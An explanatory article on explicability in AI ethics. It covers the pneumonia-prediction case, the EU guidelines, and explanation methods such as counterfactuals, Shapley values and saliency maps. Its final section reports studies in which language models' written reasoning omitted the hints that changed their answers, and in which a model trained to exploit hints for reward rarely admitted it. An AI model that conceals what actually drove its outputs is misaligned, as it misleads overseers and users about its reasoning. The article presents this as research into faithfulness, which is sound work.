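# Explicability in AI: Understanding Automated Decisions and Holding People to Account for Them

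## What the principle of explicability says

Explicability, a principle in the ethics of artificial intelligence (AI), requires that people can find out how an AI system works and who is responsible for how it works. The philosopher Luciano Floridi and his co-authors proposed it in 2018 as an addition to the four principles that medical ethics has relied on since the late 1970s. An expert group advising the European Union included it in its ethics guidelines the following year. The principle matters most when a system helps decide something important about a person, such as whether a bank lends her money or a hospital gives her a bed.

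### The pneumonia model

In the mid-1990s a large US research project tested whether machine learning, the branch of AI in which programs derive their rules from data, could predict which patients with pneumonia would die. More than three million Americans a year catch pneumonia outside hospital, and it causes over a million admissions (Brunel University seminar slides, 2018). Good predictions would let hospitals admit high-risk patients and treat the rest as outpatients. Outpatient treatment costs less and is safer for low-risk patients, since hospitals are dangerous for anyone with a weak immune system.

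Two decades later, Rich Caruana, who had worked on the project, described it with Lou and other colleagues in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (2015). The most accurate models were neural networks. On one dataset their AUC was 0.86, against 0.77 for logistic regression, an older and simpler statistical method. AUC is the probability that a model assigns a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so 0.5 is guesswork and 1 is perfect. On a second dataset the networks led by only about 0.02. Despite the networks' higher accuracy, the researchers decided that they were too risky to try on real patients.

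Their reason came from one of the less accurate methods, a program that learned if-then rules. One of its rules was that pneumonia patients with a history of asthma have a lower risk of dying than other pneumonia patients. This is medically backwards, but it correctly described the data, because hospitals had usually sent asthmatic patients with pneumonia straight to intensive care, where treatment worked so well that fewer of them died. In *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, a later talk summary for the scientific society AAAS, Caruana explained that asthmatics do have less risk, "but only if we treat them quickly and aggressively."

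The hospitals, however, wanted to use the prediction to decide who should get treatment. If they had relied on a model that gave asthmatic patients a low risk score, they would have sent those patients home without the care that had made their risk low.

Ordinary testing would probably not have caught this. Developers usually test a model on patients held out of the training data. In the dataset that Caruana and colleagues revisited, 9,847 patients were used for training and 4,352 for testing. But the test patients came from the same records, so the asthmatics among them had also received intensive care, and a model that called them low-risk would have scored well for doing so.

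Because the rule program had learned the asthma pattern, the researchers inferred that the neural networks had too. Nobody found it by looking inside the networks. The researchers knew several ways to repair it, such as retraining without the asthmatic patients, but they could not find out which other patterns of the same kind the networks had learned. Perhaps pregnant women with pneumonia also received unusually aggressive treatment, and the networks had learned to recommend sending them home as well. The team used logistic regression instead because, although it had made the same mistake about asthma, they could see the mistake and change it by hand.

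The later work partly supports their caution. Caruana and colleagues trained a newer and more readable kind of model on the same 9,847 training patients from the old dataset. It reproduced the asthma pattern and also associated chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain with a lower risk of death, two patterns the original project had not noticed. Caruana's team suspects that, as with asthma, these patients get care earlier or get more of it. They offered this explanation as something to investigate, and it remains an inference that the original networks contained the same two errors.

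The networks never reached a clinical trial, so no patient was harmed. But suppose a hospital had used one, and a doctor had followed a score she could not check and sent home an asthmatic patient who then died. The hospital had bought the most accurate product available, and the developers had trained it on truthful records. The doctor, the hospital and the developers could each blame one of the others. A doctor who relies on such a score needs to understand it well enough to notice when it does not fit her patient. She also needs to know who is responsible for it, so that someone must fix any fault she reports and the patient's family has someone to question.

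### How a model can be opaque to its makers

In conventional programming, a person writes the rules the computer follows. In machine learning, a person chooses a general form of calculation with adjustable numbers, called weights, and a training procedure sets those numbers. The procedure starts with arbitrary values, compares the model's predictions with what happened to the patients in the records, and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that reduces the error. It repeats these comparisons and adjustments many times. Nobody enters medical knowledge about asthma. If a low weight for asthma makes the predictions fit the records better, training will produce one.

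In logistic regression the result stays readable. The model computes a risk score

$s = b + w_1x_1 + w_2x_2 + \dots + w_nx_n$

where each $x$ is a fact about the patient, each $w$ is the weight on that fact and $b$ is a baseline. It then turns the score into a probability of death, $p = 1/(1+e^{-s})$. About one in ten of the pneumonia patients died, which corresponds to a score of roughly −2.2. A fact that adds one point to the score moves an average patient from a 10% risk to about 23%. Asthma has a weight of its own, and a reader who sees a minus sign in front of it knows that something is wrong. The repair consists of typing in zero or a positive number. The newer model of Caruana and colleagues also works by addition, with a curve for each fact in place of a single weight and a few extra terms for pairs of facts. That is how they could spot the chest pain problem.

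A neural network has no such line for asthma. It passes the patient's details through successive layers, each of which combines the previous layer's results into new quantities that have no medical names. The effect of asthma on the final score is spread over many weights and varies with the patient's age, blood pressure and everything else in the record. The developers can print out every weight and still be unable to explain why this patient received this score. Networks are now much larger than they were in the 1990s, which has made them even harder to explain.

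A system is opaque when people cannot trace its outputs to reasons they understand, even if they can read its code and the numbers it uses. Secrecy is a separate problem. A company can end it by publishing its model, but the model may remain just as opaque.

### Four principles from medicine and a fifth

Medical ethics had an established set of principles long before neural networks became a concern. Tom Beauchamp and James Childress set them out in *Principles of Biomedical Ethics*, and the approach based on them is called principlism. Beneficence requires doctors to do good for their patients. Non-maleficence requires them to avoid doing harm. Autonomy is the right of patients to make their own decisions about treatment. Justice is the fair distribution of treatment and other resources.

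Explicability joined this list through an attempt to tidy up AI ethics. By 2018 so many organisations had published principles for AI that a company could shop around for the set it liked best. Floridi, Cowls and colleagues (2018), in *AI4People*, the report of a European project that Floridi chaired, looked for what the sets had in common, and Floridi and Cowls (2019), in *A Unified Framework of Five Principles for AI in Society*, gave a fuller account of the method. They chose six documents that were recent, concerned AI and society as a whole, and came from reputable bodies of at least national scope:

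- the Asilomar AI Principles, from a 2017 conference in California
- the Montreal Declaration for Responsible AI
- *Ethically Aligned Design*, from the engineers' association IEEE
- a statement by the European Commission's advisory group on ethics in science
- a report by a committee of the UK House of Lords
- the tenets of the Partnership on AI, an association of companies, academics and civil society groups

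Together the six documents contained 47 principles, after Floridi and Cowls had set aside some that dealt only with research practice or an organisation's internal aims. Most of the 47 fitted under the four medical headings. The exception was a demand, found in all six documents, that people should be able to understand the decisions of AI systems and hold them to account. Floridi and Cowls named this explicability and divided it into intelligibility, which concerns the question "how does it work?", and accountability, which concerns the question "who is responsible for the way it works?" They want the first question answered both for experts, such as engineers, and for lay people, such as patients or customers.

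The six documents show a wide but rather loose concern with understanding and responsibility, and it was mainly Floridi and his co-authors who joined the two into a definite principle. Of the documents whose wording they report on this point, only the IEEE one used both "transparency" and "accountability". The House of Lords committee wrote of "intelligibility", and the Partnership of systems that are "understandable and interpretable". They quote no matching phrase from the Montreal Declaration, and the two papers give different terms for the European advisory group, "accountability" in the first and "transparency" in the second. None of this counts against the principle. Floridi and his co-authors also caution that all six documents came from global initiatives or from western liberal democracies.

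Floridi and colleagues begin their argument for a fifth principle by comparing AI to a medical treatment and asking whether people are the patients who receive it or the doctors who prescribe it. They answer that people may be either. A small fraction of humanity designs systems that change the lives of nearly everyone else. Medicine has settled rules for the relationship between doctors and patients, but with AI, they argue, people still have to negotiate the terms, and can do so only on grounds that an ordinary person can understand.

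They then argue that each of the four medical principles depends on the fifth. To know whether AI is beneficent and non-maleficent, people must be able to understand what good or harm it is doing. A hospital that used the pneumonia network could have looked at a respectable accuracy figure and missed what was happening to its asthmatic patients. Autonomy includes choosing whether to hand a decision to a machine, and people can't make that choice well without knowing how it would act in their place. Justice requires that people know whom to hold accountable after a serious failure. To know that, they need some understanding of why the failure happened, so the accountability half of explicability depends on the understanding half.

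The argument from autonomy is stronger than the one from beneficence. A hospital could learn about some of a system's harmful effects by counting deaths, without knowing how the system calculates its results. The pneumonia case suggests that counting may be a poor substitute for that knowledge, since patients would have to die before the hospital detected the harm. Either way, the argument presents explicability as enabling the other four principles, and philosophers dispute whether this makes it a principle in its own right.

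Floridi and colleagues also turned the principle into recommendations. People should be able to obtain "a factual, direct, and clear explanation" of how a system reached a socially significant decision, courts should have procedures for scrutinising such decisions, and auditors should have ways to look for unfair bias. Anyone AI has wronged should have a way to seek compensation. Floridi and colleagues wrote that this requires first allocating responsibility clearly to people or organisations.

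### The European guidelines

The principle moved into policy within weeks of *AI4People*'s publication in late November 2018. The European Commission had set up its High-Level Expert Group on AI that June, with ethics guidelines as one of its two tasks, as Smuha (2019) recounts in *The EU Approach to Ethics Guidelines for Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence*. On 18 December the group published its *Draft Ethics Guidelines*, which adopted all five principles and credited Floridi and his co-authors for them. Floridi was a member of the group, as he disclosed in his 2019 paper, so the adoption is weak evidence that outsiders had reached the same view independently.

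In the draft, the group called explicability a precondition for informed consent and proposed letting individuals request evidence of the basic parameters and instructions behind an AI decision. The draft also made the definition slightly less clear. A footnote names the two parts as intelligibility and "explainability", where Floridi and colleagues had written "accountability", and the principle's motto is "Operate transparently".

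On 8 April 2019, after receiving more than 500 comments, the group presented the final text, the European Commission's *Ethics guidelines for trustworthy AI* (2019). The group had dropped beneficence as a separate heading, which left four principles, including explicability. The guidelines are not legally binding. To make the principles usable, the group derived seven requirements from them, with separate requirements for the two halves of explicability, transparency and accountability. The AI principles of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, also separate *Transparency and explainability (Principle 1.3)* from accountability. In July 2020 the expert group added a checklist that developers (the organisations that build a system) and deployers (those that use it) can assess themselves with.

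The guidelines' passage on *Explicability* requires that processes be transparent, that organisations communicate openly what their systems can do and what they are for, and that decisions be explainable, "to the extent possible", to the people they affect directly or indirectly. The group's reason is that nobody can properly contest a decision without this information. PANELFIT, a European research project on the ethics and law of information technology, sets out the transparency requirement in more detail. Under this requirement, people should be able to demand a suitable explanation whenever a system has a significant impact on their lives. The explanation should be timely and suited to the person who asks, whether a lay person, a regulator or a researcher. The group acknowledged that making a system easier to explain may make it less accurate.

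The words "to the extent possible" matter because the group accepted that, for some models, nobody can say why a particular output came about or which combination of inputs contributed to it. It wrote that these "black box" systems need special attention and that other measures "may be required", such as traceability, auditability and transparent communication about what the system can do. Traceability means keeping records that let someone trace an output back to the data and design choices behind it. Auditability means that someone can examine the algorithms, the data and the design process. A system can therefore satisfy the European version of explicability even if nobody can explain its individual outputs.

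These measures would have helped somewhat with the pneumonia network. Records of where the data came from could have shown that asthmatic patients went straight to intensive care. An auditor could have compared the network's scores for asthmatics with what lung specialists know, but only if she had thought to check asthma, and the same goes for pregnancy and any other condition the network had misjudged. The duty of open communication would have required the hospital to tell its doctors that the score estimated the risk of dying for patients who received the usual care, which for asthmatics meant intensive care, and that it did not predict what would happen to them at home.

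## How explicability differs from interpretability

Transparency, interpretability, explainability and explicability are different properties, and a system can have one of them without the others. Writers on AI often use the terms interchangeably.

| Term | What it is a property of | Definition |
|---|---|---|
| Transparency | A disclosure | An organisation makes facts about a system known, such as its use, purpose, data, performance and limits |
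| Interpretability | A model | A person can follow the model's workings directly |
| Explainability | An output | Someone can give understandable reasons for the output, often with a separate method applied afterwards |
| Explicability | A whole arrangement of people and systems | People can learn how the system works and who is responsible for how it works |

Transparency, interpretability and explanations each need a different kind of check. *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI) in Computational Pathology* (Innani, You and colleagues, 2026) draws similar distinctions for AI that reads tissue samples. An auditor can check transparency against a list of what the developers should have published. To check interpretability, a pathologist reads the model itself, for example one that grades tumours by the size of the cell nuclei, the number of dividing cells and the density of the glands.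 An explanation from a separate method needs separate testing, because it may misdescribe the model. Innani and colleagues also distinguish contestability, the practical ability to challenge a result and have someone review it. A pathologist should be able to override the system's grade, record the disagreement and trigger a review. A hospital could pass all the other checks without having such a procedure.

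Some authors distinguish interpretability from explainability, while others use the terms interchangeably, as Zhong (2026) notes in *GFGE*. *To explain or not to explain?*, a paper on software that advises doctors, uses explainability as the umbrella term, whereas *Transparency of AI in Healthcare as a Multilayered System of Accountabilities* uses interpretability. According to NIST (2021), the US standards agency, an explanation describes the mechanism behind an output, while an interpretation relates the output to the user's purposes. By this definition, a doctor who knows that a score of 0.3 calls for a blood test has an interpretation, even if she knows nothing about the model.

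Specialists also confuse these terms. Kieser, Tschisgale and Wulff (2025) added footnotes to *AI-aided Decision-Making in Education* after publication to say that they had quoted a definition of interpretability as one of explainability, and had put the wrong term at the top of another author's classification. Because of this confusion, a hospital that asks for an "interpretable" product might get a short formula, a neural network with an explanation tool, or a good user manual, and each supplier could cite respectable literature to support its use of the word.

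### Models that a person can read

Suppose a bank scores loan applicants on their yearly income and their debts, both in thousands of pounds:

$\text{score} = 0.4 \times \text{income} - 0.6 \times \text{debt}$

The bank approves anyone who scores at least 10. An applicant with an income of 40 and debts of 15 scores 16 − 9 = 7, so the bank refuses her.

Lipton (2016), in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, describes three levels at which a person might understand such a model:

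- Simulatability concerns the whole model. A person can take the inputs and the weights and work through every step to the output in a reasonable time.
- Decomposability concerns the parts. Each input, weight and calculation has an explanation that makes intuitive sense.
- Algorithmic transparency concerns the procedure that produced the model. People understand how the training works and can prove things about it, such as that it will always settle on a single best solution.

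The loan rule passes at the first two levels. It also passes at the third if the bank obtained the weights by ordinary linear regression, whose mathematics is well understood. Neural networks usually fail at all three. Their training is hard to predict partly because, as *In Defense of Post Hoc Explanations in Medical AI* points out, tiny changes in the training data or a different ordering of it can alter the result.

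Lipton thinks no type of model is interpretable by nature. A linear formula with thousands of inputs, or a very deep decision tree, may be harder to follow than a small neural network. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), a comparison of interpretable methods, therefore limits the depth of its decision trees so that a person can still work through them. Readable weights can also mislead. In a model of flu risk, the weight on vaccination may be positive or negative depending on whether the model also includes old age and weak immunity, presumably because vulnerable people are more likely to get vaccinated. It would be a mistake to conclude from a positive weight that vaccines cause flu.

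Rudin (2018) argues in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* that when much depends on a decision, developers should build interpretable models from the start instead of attaching explanations to opaque ones. She is referring to explanations that come from a second, simpler model that imitates the original. A simpler model that always matched the original could replace it, and one that doesn't will give some wrong explanations. If the two models agree 90% of the time, a person who receives an explanation can't tell whether theirs is among the other 10%.

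An explanatory model can reproduce the original model's predictions but explain them incorrectly. Rudin considers a model that uses age and criminal history to predict whether a released prisoner will be arrested again. Both correlate with race in the datasets she has worked with. An explanatory model could therefore reproduce the predictions fairly well with a rule that someone will be arrested because he is black, even though the original model never used race. A judge who read that explanation would be misled about how the original model made its prediction.

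Developers often accept opacity because they expect greater accuracy in return. Rudin argues that the gain is often negligible when the data consist of meaningful columns, such as income or blood pressure. When she worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the competing methods differed by at most 1%. Her team gained more by reading its models to find and correct faults in the data. She also reports that three short rules, mostly about age and past offences, predict re-arrest as well as COMPAS, a commercial program that US courts use. COMPAS uses over 130 pieces of information about each person, and if clerks mistype 1% of them, about 73% of the forms will contain at least one error.

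These examples show that simple models sometimes match complex ones, but not how often. In the pneumonia project, the neural networks outperformed logistic regression by a wide margin on one dataset. Images are an even harder case, because single pixels mean nothing to a reader. Grote (2023), in *The Allure of Simplicity*, doubts that very simple models are feasible in medicine and prefers neural networks with some readable components. His example is a network for mammograms that incorporates how radiologists reason from earlier cases.

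Rudin's argument against explanations is strong when the explanation comes from a second model that approximates the first, but weaker when it is a single true statement about the original model. If the bank tells the applicant that she would have got the loan with debts of 10, it leaves out nearly everything about the model, but the statement is exactly right.

### What would have changed the result

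The applicant needed three more points. With debts of 10 she would have scored 16 − 6 = 10, and with an income of 47.5 she would have scored 19 − 9 = 10. These are counterfactual explanations, which state the smallest change in the inputs that would have changed the output. Here each one changes a single input. Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell (2017) proposed them for automated decisions in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* because people can use them to understand a decision, contest it or get a better result next time without learning how the model works.

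In general, finding a counterfactual is a minimisation:

$\min_{x'} \; d(x, x') \quad \text{subject to} \quad f(x') = y'$

Here $x$ stands for the applicant's real details, $x'$ for the altered details, $f$ for the model, $y'$ for the desired result and $d$ for the distance between the two sets of details. Wachter and colleagues solve it in this form:

$\min_{x'} \max_{\lambda} \; \lambda\,(f(x') - y')^2 + d(x, x')$

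The first term is large when the altered details don't produce the desired result, and the second is large when they differ greatly from the real details. The program solves for $x'$, increases $\lambda$, and repeats until the result is close enough to the desired one. This resembles training, except that the weights stay fixed and the program adjusts the inputs. The same search works on a neural network.

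The result depends on how one measures distance. Measured in pounds, cutting debt by £5,000 is a smaller change than raising income by £7,500. But incomes may vary much more than debts, so Wachter and colleagues suggest dividing each change by the typical spread of that input. If the typical spread is £15,000 for incomes and £5,000 for debts, the rise in income counts as 0.5 and the cut in debt as 1, so raising income becomes the smaller change. If one instead squares the changes in pounds before adding them, the nearest solution is to raise income by about £2,300 and cut debt by about £3,500. All these explanations are true of the model, but whoever picks the distance measure decides which one the applicant receives, so Wachter and colleagues recommend often giving people several.

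They tried the method on a small neural network with 941 weights, which predicted law students' first-year grades from their race, earlier grades and entrance exam scores. For each student, they searched for the changes that would produce an average prediction. A badly chosen distance measure gave some absurd results, including an earlier grade average of −1.6. With the measure they recommend, the counterfactual for one black student was an exam score of 33.5 and being white. No student can act on that, but it shows that the prediction depended on race, which is a good reason to contest the prediction.

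A counterfactual describes the model, which may be wrong about the world. One from the pneumonia network, for example, could have indicated that a patient would be at lower risk if she had asthma. Wachter and colleagues also produced counterfactuals for a network that scored women's risk of diabetes, such as the insulin level at which one woman's score would have been 0.51. A treatment that changed her insulin would not necessarily change her risk of the disease. Their method treats the inputs as independent, and they accept that doctors choosing a treatment may need a causal model.

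Credit scores have a similar weakness. Lipton notes that people can improve their debt ratio by asking for a higher credit limit and spending the same as before, which makes them no better at repaying a loan.

### How much each input contributed

A doctor may want to know which facts about a patient produced a high risk score. Feature attribution methods divide the score among the inputs. The best-known method uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a team's winnings among its players.

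Suppose a model predicts a 10% risk for a patient when given neither of two facts about them, A and B. The prediction is 30% with A alone, 20% with B alone, and 60% with both. The Shapley value divides the 50-point rise between A and B by averaging what each adds over the two possible orders. A adds 20 points when it comes first and 40 when it comes second, so it receives 30. B adds 10 points when it comes first and 30 when it comes second, so it receives 20. The starting 10 points plus 30 and 20 make 60.

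For any number of inputs $m$, the value for input $i$ is

$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq M \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(m-|S|-1)!}{m!}\,\bigl(v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr)$

where $M$ is the set of all inputs, $S$ is any group of inputs that leaves out $i$, and $v(S)$ is the average prediction when one knows only the inputs in $S$. The bracket on the right is what $i$ adds to that group. The fraction is the share of all possible orders in which exactly the members of $S$ come before $i$. With two inputs it equals one half each time, and the formula for A becomes, as *Is Shapley Explanation for a model unique?* (2021) writes it out,

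$\phi_A = \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{A\}) - v(\{\})\bigr] + \tfrac{1}{2}\bigl[v(\{A,B\}) - v(\{B\})\bigr] = \tfrac{1}{2}(20) + \tfrac{1}{2}(40) = 30$

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) turned this idea into a widely used method called SHAP. The paper showed that, among methods that explain an output as a sum of contributions from the inputs, only Shapley values meet three conditions. The contributions must add up to the prediction. A missing input must have a contribution of zero. If the model changes so that an input matters more, its contribution must not fall.

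The proof is hard to apply in practice because most models cannot run with half of their inputs missing, so someone has to estimate what they would have predicted. A common shortcut is to fill the gaps with values from other people's records, as if the inputs were independent of one another. The number of groups of inputs also doubles with each extra input and passes a million with twenty inputs, so programs usually work from a sample of the groups.

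Attributions also leave out how the inputs interact. Separately, A and B add 20 and 10 points, but together they add 50. The Shapley value splits the extra 20 points equally, so A is credited with 30 points and B with 20. A different model, in which A always added 30 points and B always added 20, would give the same attributions. A doctor who sees only these numbers can't tell whether A is dangerous on its own or mainly in combination with B.

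Under the loan rule, two correct explanations of the same refusal can emphasise different factors. Suppose the average applicant has an income of 50 and debts of 10, and therefore scores 14. An attribution that treats income and debt as independent assigns −4 points to the refused applicant's lower income and −3 to her higher debts, which takes the score from 14 to 7. Her income lowered her score more, but the counterfactual, the smallest change in pounds that would have got her the loan, is a cut in her debts. The explanations differ because the attribution compares her with the average applicant and the counterfactual compares her with the threshold.

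LIME, another common attribution method, approximates the model's behaviour only near one case. It makes many altered copies of a patient's data, runs the model on them and fits a simple weighted sum to the results, counting the copies closest to the real patient most heavily. Grote gives an invented example in which a patient in intensive care has a high predicted risk of kidney failure. The explanation might attribute 25% to advanced age, 20% to high blood pressure and 15% to creatinine, a waste product that doctors measure in the blood.

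### Images, written reasons and the inside of a network

For image models, the usual explanation is a heat map, which colours the regions that most affected the output. Some methods calculate how sensitive the output is to small changes in each pixel or internal signal. Others cover parts of the image one at a time and record how much the output changes. Innani and colleagues warn that covering part of an image with a blank square can distort the result, because the square doesn't resemble anything in real tissue. A heat map also doesn't show how the model used the region it highlights. Rudin gives the example of a dog photograph whose heat maps for "Siberian husky" and "transverse flute" look essentially the same.

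Language models can give reasons in words, either as steps before the answer or as a justification after it. Innani and colleagues include such written rationales among the possible outputs of pathology systems. According to Kieser and colleagues, researchers have turned to prompts that draw out an explanation partly because attribution methods need enormous computing power on models with billions of weights. The explanation is easy to read, but the model generates it in the same way as any other text, and it is not a record of the calculation. Lipton observes that people can also explain their decisions in words that are unlikely to reveal how their brains worked.

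Mechanistic interpretability examines the calculation itself. Researchers look for parts of a network that correspond to something recognisable, trace how those parts affect one another, and alter one to see whether the output changes as they expect. In 2025 Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic published *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, a study of the company's model Claude 3.5 Haiku. When they asked it for the capital of the state containing Dallas, it answered Austin. They found activity corresponding to Texas between the prompt and the answer, and when they replaced it with activity corresponding to California, the model answered Sacramento. When the model added 36 and 59, one pathway estimated the sum while another worked out the last digit. But when they asked how it had found the answer, it described carrying the one, the method taught in school.

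Tracing of this kind could eventually make a network interpretable, but it doesn't yet, because a doctor still can't follow the whole model directly. *Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) defines a black box as a model that is "temporarily or persistently" non-interpretable, which allows for a network that developers come to understand only after building it.

### An interpretable rule that nobody answers for

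All these methods concern how a model works. In *What do algorithms explain?*, Renftle, Trittenbach and colleagues (2024) imagine a woman named Alice whose spam filter has flagged an email. They list seven questions she might ask, such as why the filter flagged this message and why it disagrees with her. They conclude that current explanation algorithms can help only with questions that amount to asking how to represent the model as a simple function of things people understand. None of the seven questions is about who built the filter or who could change it. This omission hardly matters for a spam filter, because Alice can open the message herself.

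The bank's rule is fully interpretable, but the refused loan applicant may be unable to find out who set the threshold at 10. If it had been 7, she would have got the money. Data on past loans can show how many borrowers with each score failed to repay, but someone at the bank must still decide how many failures are acceptable. The formula also doesn't show whether the figure of 15 for her debts is correct. If the bank's record is out of date and she owes only 10, the refusal is wrong even though the arithmetic is right. A counterfactual would help her notice the error, which is one of the uses Wachter and colleagues intended, but she would still need someone with the authority to correct the record and reverse the refusal.

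When several people are involved in an automated decision, it can easily happen that none of them takes responsibility for it. *The Dual Nature of Explicability in AI Ethics* (Cheon, 2025) distinguishes the developers of an algorithm, the managers who adopt it, the staff who make decisions with it, the people affected by those decisions, and the regulators. At the bank, the developers may have suggested 10 as a placeholder and expected the managers to change it. The managers may have assumed that 10 came from the data. The loan officer, the only person the applicant meets, may have no power to depart from it.

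Interpretability does not guarantee that users understand the system. Experts may be able to read a model that means nothing to its users, and the applicant learns nothing from the bank's simple formula if the bank never shows it to them. Herzog (2021), in *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability*, points out that developers of opaque models can choose from attractive, partly standardised explanation tools, while developers of interpretable models have few tools for presenting them to users. An opaque model may therefore seem easier to understand than an interpretable one. Herzog calls for research on tools that would make interpretable models explicable as well.

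Suppose a hospital uses a neural network to look for early cancer in chest scans. Nobody can say why a particular scan received a low score. But the hospital has published how the network performed on the hospital's own patients, by age, sex and type of scanner, and which tumours the network tends to miss. A named radiologist is responsible for the network, must answer to the hospital board for its mistakes and can switch it off. A patient who doubts her result can have another radiologist read the scan within a week, and that reading replaces the network's.

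The bank lacks the accountability that explicability requires, and the hospital lacks much of the intelligibility. Its patients can learn what the network is for and how often it fails, but not how it reached a result. NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023) makes a similar division, listing "accountable and transparent" and "explainable and interpretable" as separate characteristics of trustworthy AI, and explicability requires elements of both.

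The loan applicant may be able to prove that the bank used the wrong figure for her debts but find nobody who will act on the proof. The hospital patient can get her result corrected, but the radiologist who corrects it may never learn why the network missed the tumour, or which other patients' tumours it has missed for the same reason.

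## What tests of AI explanations have found

An explanation of an AI output can misreport what produced the output, or it can be accurate without helping its reader make better decisions. Faithfulness is the degree to which an explanation reports what actually produced the output, and researchers test it by experimenting on the model, without human participants. They test usefulness by comparing the decisions people make with and without the explanation. An explanation can do well on one kind of test and badly on the other. In one large medical trial, heat maps correctly showed what was wrong with a model, but the clinicians who saw them still followed the model.

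### Heat maps from networks that have learned nothing

A faithful explanation has to change when the model changes. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether heat maps do. They replaced the weights of a network that could recognise photographs with random numbers, layer by layer from the output back, until nothing it had learned was left. At each stage they made a new heat map of the same photograph and compared it with the original map.

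In a model with two inputs, $f(x) = w_1x_1 + w_2x_2$, the simplest explanation is the gradient, which measures how much the output changes when each input changes slightly. Here the gradient is the pair of weights $(w_1, w_2)$, so new weights give a new explanation. In large networks, heat maps based on the plain gradient and on a popular method called GradCAM also changed when the weights did. Two other methods, Guided BackProp and Guided GradCAM, produced almost the same heat map even when the weights changed, so their heat maps for a picture of a junco, a small bird, hardly depended on whether the network could recognise birds.

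In a second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images, so that a handwritten 0 might be labelled 7, and trained networks until they had memorised more than 95% of the shuffled labels. The networks did no better than chance on new images, yet Guided BackProp still highlighted most of the digit, as if the networks had recognised it. Adebayo and colleagues give the example of CT scans with randomly assigned diagnoses. If an explanation stays the same after the diagnoses are randomised, it explains nothing about how scans relate to diagnoses.

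These heat maps look convincing because they resemble the output of an edge detector, a simple program that traces outlines without a model or training data. A person who sees the outline of a bird assumes that the network was using the bird. For some methods, the maps looked much the same after randomisation, but the signs, which show whether a pixel counted for or against the output, had changed completely. Someone who only looked at the pictures could have missed this.

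A later paper, *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021), argues that the result depends on the task. In its experiments, each image contained two objects, such as a digit and a shape, and each network learned to identify only one. Guided BackProp then highlighted that object, and its maps looked clearly different from those of a random network. Failing the original test is therefore not conclusive evidence against a method, and passing it is weak evidence in favour, since a map can change with the weights and still mark the wrong pixels, and the correct map is generally unknown.

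Comparing a heat map with radiologists' markings of the diseased area on each scan tests whether the map agrees with medicine, not whether it shows what the model relied on. Suppose a network diagnoses pneumonia from signs of old age in the bones. A faithful map would highlight the bones and score badly against markings on the lungs, while a map that always highlighted the lungs would score well. Agreement with radiologists is therefore reassuring only if there are other reasons to think the map is faithful.

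### Methods that contradict each other

Without a correct explanation to compare against, researchers can at least check whether different methods agree about the same output. Krishna, Han and colleagues (2022), in *The Disagreement Problem in Explainable Machine Learning*, first interviewed 25 data scientists at US technology and finance companies. Of these, 22 almost always used more than one explanation method, and 21 had often seen the methods disagree. One described a refused loan where a past bankruptcy counted towards the refusal in one explanation and against it in another. The data scientist would have trusted the model based on the first explanation but not the second.

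Krishna and colleagues then measured disagreement in several ways. The simplest compares the $k$ inputs that each method ranks as most important:

$\text{agreement} = \dfrac{|T_a \cap T_b|}{k}$

where $T_a$ and $T_b$ are the two lists. If each method names five inputs and three appear on both lists, the agreement is 0.6. Stricter measures also require the inputs to be in the same order or to push the output in the same direction. Across four real datasets, six explanation methods and eight models, the methods often disagreed. When 24 data scientists then saw pairs of conflicting explanations, 86% of their responses amounted to an arbitrary rule, such as choosing a favourite method, or to not knowing what to do.

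Two explanations can disagree and both be true. In the previous section, one true explanation of the refused loan emphasised the applicant's income and another her debts, because they answered different questions. But a doctor who sees one list of important inputs usually doesn't know that another standard method would have produced a different one.

People with something to hide can also exploit the choice of method. In a 2023 post on a statistics blog, a researcher who signs as Jessica describes a talk by the computer scientist Ulrike von Luxburg on this problem. A lender that wants to hide why it refused a loan can pick whichever method gives the least revealing answer, and that answer will still be faithful by some definition. Von Luxburg had little more hope for honest lenders. Mathematicians can prove that attribution methods work for simple models, but people hardly need them there.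 In a large network, an attribution averages over so many interactions between inputs that a guarantee about the average is of little use.

### What language models leave out of their reasoning

Many language models now write out a chain of reasoning before they answer, which might seem to make other explanation methods unnecessary. Researchers have tested this reasoning by planting hints:

1. They ask the model a multiple-choice question and record its answer.
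2. They ask again, adding a hint that favours a particular wrong answer, for instance that a Stanford professor believes the answer is C.
3. If the model switches to C, they conclude that the hint influenced it.
4. They check whether the written reasoning acknowledges the hint.

The faithfulness rate is the share of these switched answers for which the reasoning acknowledges the hint. When researchers at Anthropic ran the test in 2025, the rate was 25% for their company's Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39% for the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, according to *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026). Reasoning that left out the hint tended to be longer than reasoning that mentioned it, so length does not indicate faithfulness. The Anthropic researchers also studied training in which a model learned to exploit hints for reward, and found that its reasoning mentioned doing so less than 2% of the time.

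Young repeated the test on 12 reasoning models whose weights anyone can download, the newest from around the beginning of 2026. He used 498 questions and six kinds of hint, and the models switched to the hinted answer 10,276 times. The reasoning acknowledged the hint in 69.7% of these cases, with rates ranging from 39.7% for ByteDance's Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. Larger models did not have clearly higher rates. The rate also varied widely with the kind of hint. It was 79.4% when the hint was that someone had obtained the answer from the key without authorisation, but 35.5% when the hint was that the model itself had given this answer in an earlier conversation.

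These percentages depend heavily on the test, so they are not good evidence of progress since 2025. DeepSeek-R1 scored 39% in Anthropic's test, 74.8% in Young's, and 59% in another hint test, reported in Chua and Evans's *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (2025). Young's hints were more explicit than Anthropic's, his standard for an acknowledgement was probably looser, and the model may have been updated between the two tests. Classifying the responses in Young's data a second way raised the overall rate from 69.7% to 82.6%. Comparisons within one test are safer. In Chua and Evans's test, an ordinary DeepSeek model without the reasoning training scored 7%, compared with 59% for DeepSeek-R1.

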